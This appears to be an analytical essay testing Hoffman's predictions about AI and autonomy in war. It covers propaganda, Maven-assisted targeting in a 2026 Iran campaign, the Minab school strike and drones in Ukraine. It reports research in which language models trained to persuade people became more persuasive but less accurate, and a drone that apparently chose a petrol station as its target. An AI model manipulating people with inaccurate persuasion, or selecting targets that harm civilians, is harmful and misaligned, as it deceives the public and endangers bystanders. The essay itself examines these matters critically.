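Hoffman's second reason to expect weaker political control is that unmanned weapons reduce the casualties and political risk of war. He predicts that leaders will find it easier to start wars over minor interests, and easier to continue them because few families are losing anyone. But he also expects the public to see any need to send people into combat as a sign that policy has failed, which would make it harder for governments to send soldiers even as sending machines becomes easier.

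*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that human passions will make machine wars "easier to start, harder to finish", and just as messy. It also argues that killing people will remain the aim because human suffering does more than wrecked equipment to change a government's mind. Its evidence is historical analogy, from Thucydides to Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons, so it makes the mechanism plausible but does not measure its effect.

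The American decision to attack Iran in February 2026 is hard to attribute to autonomy, although it seems to fit Hoffman's argument. It would fit only if the White House was more willing to attack because it expected machines to spare American lives, but missiles and crewed aircraft had offered much the same advantage for decades. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, mostly with crewed aircraft, without losing anyone in combat. Fear of Iran's nuclear programme, Israel's part in the war and a belief that Iran was weak could each have led to the same decision, even if Washington had expected heavier losses.

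Governments at war face political pressure over harm to civilians as well as over their own losses. After the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Senate Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask whether AI had helped select the target, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Replacing pilots with robots does not remove the pressure over civilian harm.

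People may well prefer a drone strike to a ground invasion, but possibly only because they dislike ground invasions. To show that robots make force more acceptable, researchers would have to describe the same mission to different survey groups, changing only whether a drone, a crewed aircraft or ground troops carried it out. Only the comparison between the drone and the crewed aircraft would test Hoffman's claim.

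The Russia–Ukraine war fits Hoffman's argument less well. *Ghost in the Machine* cites a Royal United Services Institute estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. Ukraine's president wanted a million more for 2024. By the summer of 2026, the war was in its fifth year and had killed soldiers on a scale that Europe had not seen since 1945, so low casualties cannot explain its length. Ukraine is fighting for its existence as a state, foreign aid has helped it to continue, and Russia's government controls television and punishes dissent.

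Drones may also have prolonged the war in Ukraine by letting armies hold ground with fewer soldiers than they would otherwise need. Russia invaded with about 150,000 troops, a quarter of the number the Soviet Union used in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and later came to depend more on drones and missiles. If so, machines can lengthen wars even when losses are terrible, a possibility Hoffman did not consider.

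Hoffman's prediction about sending people fits events better. Western governments gave Ukraine weapons, money and intelligence for years without sending ground forces. But fear of a direct war with a nuclear-armed Russia explains that restraint at least as well as any new reluctance to risk soldiers.

### Citizens and soldiers

Hoffman also expects robots to weaken the tie between an army and the society it serves. If soldiers no longer run risks for the public, people may stop seeing them as a profession that deserves special respect. His claim that autonomy is a full military revolution rests largely on this prediction.

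American and British forces have shrunk. *Ghost in the Machine* puts the American active-duty force at 1.28 million in 2024, the smallest since 1940, and reports that the services missed their 2023 recruiting goals by a combined 41,000. The US Army met its goal the next year after lowering it from 65,000 to 55,000. Britain's army shrank from 109,600 soldiers in 2000 to 76,950.

Fewer citizens therefore know a soldier, but robots did not cause most of this. Britain's cuts began long before it had many unmanned systems, and the essay attributes part of the American shortfall to poor living conditions for military families. Governments may even be buying machines because they cannot find recruits.

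### Propaganda and its effects

In 2017 Hoffman expected software to increase the "mass, frequency, and customization" of propaganda. A country's own government or a foreign power could use it to inflame or calm the public.

The supply of AI-generated propaganda has grown much as Hoffman said it would. In his *Small Wars Journal* article *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (2025), he cites a pro-Chinese campaign that put out videos with AI-generated newscasters in 2022. According to another article in the journal, an AI system can produce thousands of messages at once, each fitted to one person's psychological profile. Both examples show what AI can produce, but not whether it persuades people. A fake video can reach millions of people without changing anyone's mind if they scroll past it, recognise it as fake or already agree with it.

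The best evidence that AI can persuade comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, and giving it the right instructions made it up to 27% more effective. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

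This supports Hoffman's general expectation but not his emphasis on customisation. Laboratory conditions also differ greatly from those of war. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, whereas a hostile government has to get people's attention first. Shifting an opinion on a policy question is also easier than making a population under attack stop wanting to fight.

Taiwan is a harder test, since China has the motive and the means to influence the Taiwanese public. Hoffman's 2025 article reports that China's campaigns there have not been very effective despite continued pressure. But the study he cites dates from 2022, before chatbots were widely used.

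### Cognitive warfare

The 2025 article is about "cognitive warfare", a term for efforts to influence how an opponent thinks and decides, though there is no agreed definition. Hoffman starts with a definition that covers targeted messages and other nonviolent methods aimed at leaders or the public, and by the end he has widened it to include improving and protecting one's own side's decisions. He questions the word "warfare" and prefers the Chinese military's term, "cognitive domain operations". But he thinks the subject is partly a military matter, because China and Russia intend to confuse commanders in wartime and voters in peacetime.

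Armstrong (2025), in *Cognitive Warfare Fails the Cognitive Test*, replies that this is political warfare under a new name. The American diplomat George Kennan described political warfare in 1948 as the use of every means "short of war", including alliances, economic aid and covert support for friendly groups, to achieve national objectives. Armstrong thinks a focus on messages leaves most of this out, and that giving the problem to the military guarantees a late response. He also rejects Hoffman's statement that the target is the mind, arguing that changing minds is a means of getting the other country to stop resisting.

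One of the critic's objections fails because Hoffman replaces the word "or" in his definition with "and" later in the same article. The "or" had seemed to allow for a cognitive advantage with no political purpose. The critic's larger objection is stronger. If a foreign power persuades a public not to support a war, and the war never happens, it is odd to call that a change in the nature of war. Clausewitz's passion is a force within a war, and much of the propaganda that worries Hoffman would take effect before a war began.

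Hoffman himself seems to have moved in this direction. In 2017 he listed the manipulation of foreign populations among the ways autonomy would change war's nature. But in 2025 he wrote that new ways of influencing people's will and beliefs were changing war's "evolving character".

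## Friction, command judgement and machines in battle

Hoffman expected friction to persist in wars fought with machines. He thought AI would reduce the errors that come from fatigue and fear, but add new ones when machines broke down, algorithms degraded or software learned something its makers had not intended. Headquarters would have clearer intelligence, but commanders who relied on compromised databases would be more likely to miscalculate. The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a good test of these predictions because the US military had never before used AI to select targets on such a scale, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

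### How the Maven Smart System works

The main AI software in the campaign was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It is a decision-support system, which proposes targets and plans but formally leaves the decision to a person. It works roughly like this:

1. Maven takes in radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
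2. Image-recognition software flags objects of interest and does routine work such as counting vehicles. Human analysts check its labels.
3. Language models such as Claude scan and summarise relevant documents.
4. Maven suggests possible targets and helps staff rank them.
5. It identifies the unit best placed to strike each target and generates options for the attack, including the direction of approach and the weapon.
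6. A person approves the strike.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described the combined picture and the attack options in a March talk. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* covers the image analysis and explains that analysts previously had to consult several disconnected systems. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that Palantir can automate parts of the process until the operator only approves a target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targets on a phone or tablet.

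O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defence analyst Arquilla puts the average in the opening weeks at about 500 a day and calculates that this left just under three minutes to consider each target. But his calculation assumes that one team works through the targets in turn. Many teams can work at once, and planners had chosen many of the fixed sites long before the war. The reviews may well have been too hasty, but his calculation can't show that they were.

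The evidence is better for the new kinds of error Hoffman expected. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved since, but these figures show that changing conditions can still cause friction by making an algorithm less accurate.

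*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence for advocates' claim that it reduces harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, but the timing alone does not prove that Maven was responsible, since more strikes or looser rules could also have increased the harm.

### The strike on the school in Minab

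On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, beside a Revolutionary Guard compound in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, count at least 95 wounded and at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites an Iranian figure of at least 175 dead. Iranian state media have reported 182 dead, including 168 children.

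The mistake began years before the war. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016, images show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in an intelligence tool. But that tool had no link to the official target database, The Decoder reports, citing the Los Angeles Times. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

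The Pentagon's targeting platform displayed warnings that old intelligence needed checking, which gave the military a chance to catch the error. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets, according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

An investigator from outside Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, submitted a report in April, but the command held on to it. By early July nobody had ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts examine all the imagery and other evidence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation had replaced that stage, and that the delay was due to failures going back years. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Most of what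 the public knows about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have reasons to shift the blame.

Albergotti blames people rather than AI for the mistake. His sources say the compound was a "deliberate" target, meaning analysts had selected it in advance, and that it had probably been on a list the military had built up over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Even Iranian business listings showed the school, and Albergotti thinks an AI system would probably have avoided the mistake.

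Arquilla calls the strike a "terrible man-machine failure". In his account, AI used data from before the school opened, and the people responsible for the decision did not check recent satellite images. He attributes the failure to the Air Force's obsession with tempo.

The later reporting supports Albergotti's account of how the error arose, since an unread note and an outdated database could have misdirected a missile without any AI. His belief that AI would have prevented it is less convincing, because a program that relied on the same database would also have identified the site as a naval facility. Arquilla is more persuasive about haste, because commanders skipped the warnings to get targets faster. To determine how much AI contributed to the error, investigators would need to establish whether Maven recommended or ranked the site, and whether commanders would have checked it in a slower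 campaign.

### Old data and corrupted data

Minab does not quite fit Hoffman's warning about compromised databases, which concerned enemy action. He wrote of cyber intrusions that would make officers distrust their own command systems, and of opponents who would "inject uncertainty deliberately". The reported cause at Minab was neglect by the American military, with no sign of Iranian tampering.

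Neglected data and tampered data need different remedies. A warning that an entry is ten years old can protect against neglect if someone acts on it. It does not protect against an intruder who moves the coordinates and changes the date to last week, because the entry would then look freshly checked. A commander who followed every warning would still hit the wrong building. Arquilla blurs this difference when he treats Minab as confirming an Air Force document's warning that inaccurate data can "poison" AI systems.

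Hoffman's broader expectation that friction would survive has held up well, although much of the friction at Minab was of a kind that predates AI. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions. He said AI can speed up that kind of error if it merely copies existing military tasks. Although software does not get tired or frightened, it can increase the number of decisions that people in that state have to approve.

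### The commander's eye

Hoffman considered the effect on commanders' judgement more significant than the other changes he summarised. A general with *coup d'oeil*, Clausewitz's term for the quick grasp of a situation, might realise from a few movements on a ridge that an attack was a feint. Clausewitz believed this ability came from talent, study and, above all, experience of war, rather than from formulas and mechanics.

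Hoffman suggested that commanders would acquire a "cyber d'oeil", an automated grasp of the battlefield drawn from large amounts of data. He was unsure how much of the commander's own intuition, or *coup d'oeil*, would remain. In the 2017 essay he wrote that AI will "rarely" displace this intuition entirely, but in the next sentence he wrote that it will be "replaced—or at least augmented". In his West Point remarks he mentioned only augmentation, though he added that Clausewitz might prove wrong about formulas.

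He also called the partnership "System 3". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had popularised a distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). System 3 would combine a person and a machine to get the most out of both. For example, if a brigade commander suspected that a quiet sector was a trap, software could search weeks of drone footage for signs of an ambush and set out the options, and the commander would choose.

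This sounds sensible, but it helps least when the commander and the software disagree. Hoffman saw the difficulty in 2017, writing that the challenge was to build learning systems that recognise when to break their own rules. He thought "the human genius of warfare" lay in that decision. Calling the combination System 3 does not explain who should make the decision, or how an officer can tell a brilliant recommendation from a bad one.

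Hoffman asked whether a program's training could substitute for a commander's experience. In a simulated dogfight, it can. Arquilla describes a 2020 contest in which an AI called Falco beat an elite F-16 pilot in all five rounds, after training on the equivalent of about twelve years of flying. He also cites a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning in which a small force defeated a much larger attacking force. The small force used AI to manage all its reconnaissance, while officers managed the attackers' reconnaissance. One wargame is weak evidence, but it fits Hoffman's idea that AI can help a commander see what is happening.

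A dogfight simulator produces a clear winner within minutes and can run again immediately. Generals fight few campaigns, and historians still argue about why some of those campaigns failed. A program therefore has much less to learn from when deciding whether to attack at all.

The partnership is also vulnerable to automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Arquilla thinks people with the final say clearly tend to defer to the algorithm, both in Israel's use of AI in Gaza and in the American campaign. But he infers this largely from the number of civilians killed, which permissive rules could also explain. To establish bias, he would need evidence that reviewers accepted bad recommendations from the machine that they would have rejected from a colleague. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, is more cautious, describing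 automation bias as a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

The reported failure at Minab was partly the reverse of automation bias, because the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it. Two and a half weeks before the strike, Hoffman (2026) predicted in *AI and Critical Thinking* that AI tools would alert commanders to outdated assumptions and overlooked risks, and that this "should be invaluable". An alert is valuable only if ignoring it takes some effort or has consequences. A rule requiring a named officer to re-verify the old entry before any strike might have helped more than a more capable model.

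Hoffman's main worry in that article was that students who rely on AI may become officers with "flabby thinking" who are less able to question a machine's output. He cited research from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University suggesting that chatbots may reduce critical thinking, and a small MIT study with similar results, but acknowledged that the research was not conclusive. Senior commanders in 2026 had trained long before chatbots existed, so relying on AI as students cannot explain Minab. If he is right about today's students, the consequences will appear later.

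He remained optimistic about well-trained officers working with AI, and thought a good language model could challenge a staff that deferred too much to rank. In his book review *Human, Machine, War*, Hoffman (2025) had also criticised a chapter for emphasising faster decisions over better information. That standard is useful for Iran, where Maven made targeting faster, but the commanders at Minab needed a better reason to believe that the target was military.

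### Ukraine and the fighting on land

In 2017 Hoffman thought that autonomy might affect land forces least, because soldiers interact so closely with civilians and enemy fighters. That no longer describes combat well. According to Arquilla, drones now dominate the fighting on the ground in Ukraine as well as in the Black Sea. He argues that AI-equipped drones have helped slow the Russians' daily advance to less than that of the British on the Somme.

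But a drone cannot search a cellar, calm a crowd or govern a captured town. If Hoffman meant these parts of a soldier's work, his reasoning still holds. He also hedged the claim and warned that landpower was "not immune".

Much of the change comes from remote control rather than autonomy. Arquilla writes that Ukraine makes far more drones than it has trained operators, so one person often guides several into the battle area and identifies their targets. AI then takes over for the final attack. It can also finish an attack after Russian jamming cuts the radio link.

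Finding targets without a person is harder. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because soldiers and equipment are camouflaged. Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to the publication leave the final decision to strike to a human because they consider the risk to bystanders too high. This is compatible with Arquilla's account if the person selects the target and the software only flies the drone over the last stretch. The drone that apparently chose a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 shows that Russia may not accept the same limit.

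Camouflage illustrates how chance and adaptation persist despite automation. If a program learns to recognise a tank, the tank's crew can cover its outline with branches or build a decoy. The program's makers can train it on the new disguise, but the crew can then change the disguise again, in line with Murray's argument about adaptive enemies.

Hoffman's prediction that there would be no battles without human contestants is safer. Soldiers still hold positions in Ukraine, and operators direct most of what Arquilla describes. Arquilla sees these operations as first steps towards a war of intelligent machines, but machines could do most of the attacking while people remained the main targets. In *Winter Isn’t Coming, but HAL’s Grandkids Are*, a 2018 War on the Rocks review of Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, Hoffman came close to describing this when he wrote that machines would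 in effect be "the foot soldiers and the supporting staff".

Hoffman's third claim about battle was that autonomy would have its biggest effects at the tactical level. The war with Iran supports this claim. American forces hit thousands of targets, and by July their commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran kept striking US forces and shipping. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Arquilla argues that heavy bombing did not win the wars in Korea or Vietnam, and he expects AI to be more useful in close support of troops and ships.

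But tactical and strategic effects are hard to separate. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which was more than a tactical result, although his son succeeded him and the war continued. The deaths at Minab came from a tactical error but became a matter for Congress and the UN Security Council. Hoffman's claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. If autonomy took decisions about war away from governments, that would surely matter more than any improvement in tactics.

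### The forecast of a decade

Hoffman's timing is hard to judge because he kept changing what he was predicting. In 2017 he wrote that "deep-learning AI" was at least a decade away. In the 2018 review he wrote that "this kind of AI" was at least a decade away, just after quoting a forecast of robots that would work in swarms, make autonomous decisions and use lethal force. In the 2019 version he wrote that autonomy beyond narrow, task-specific uses was "at least a decade or two" away.

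| Version | What he said was still to come | Earliest date implied | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Deep-learning AI | 2027 | Already in use when he wrote |
| 2018 | Robot swarms that decide and kill | 2028 | Partly here, with people still choosing many targets |
| 2019 | Autonomy beyond narrow tasks | 2029 | Here in general-purpose software, but limited in weapons |

The 2019 wording is the clearest, but it was too cautious about software. Language models can summarise intelligence, write code and play a head of government in a crisis game, well beyond a single narrow task. Robots have advanced more unevenly. Arquilla reports that the US Navy used fully autonomous drone swarms in exercises off Key West in 2026, but much of the autonomy he describes in Ukraine is confined to the last part of an attack. General-purpose AI therefore reached headquarters before general-purpose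 robots reached the front, which readers would not have expected from Hoffman's emphasis on autonomous weapons and swarms.

By February 2026 Hoffman was writing that AI was "now delivering impactful results in wartime operations", especially in intelligence and targeting, though later in the same article he said it was "yet to prove itself in our profession". Both statements can be true, because AI could be good at finding targets without being good at advising a commander on which ones are worth attacking.
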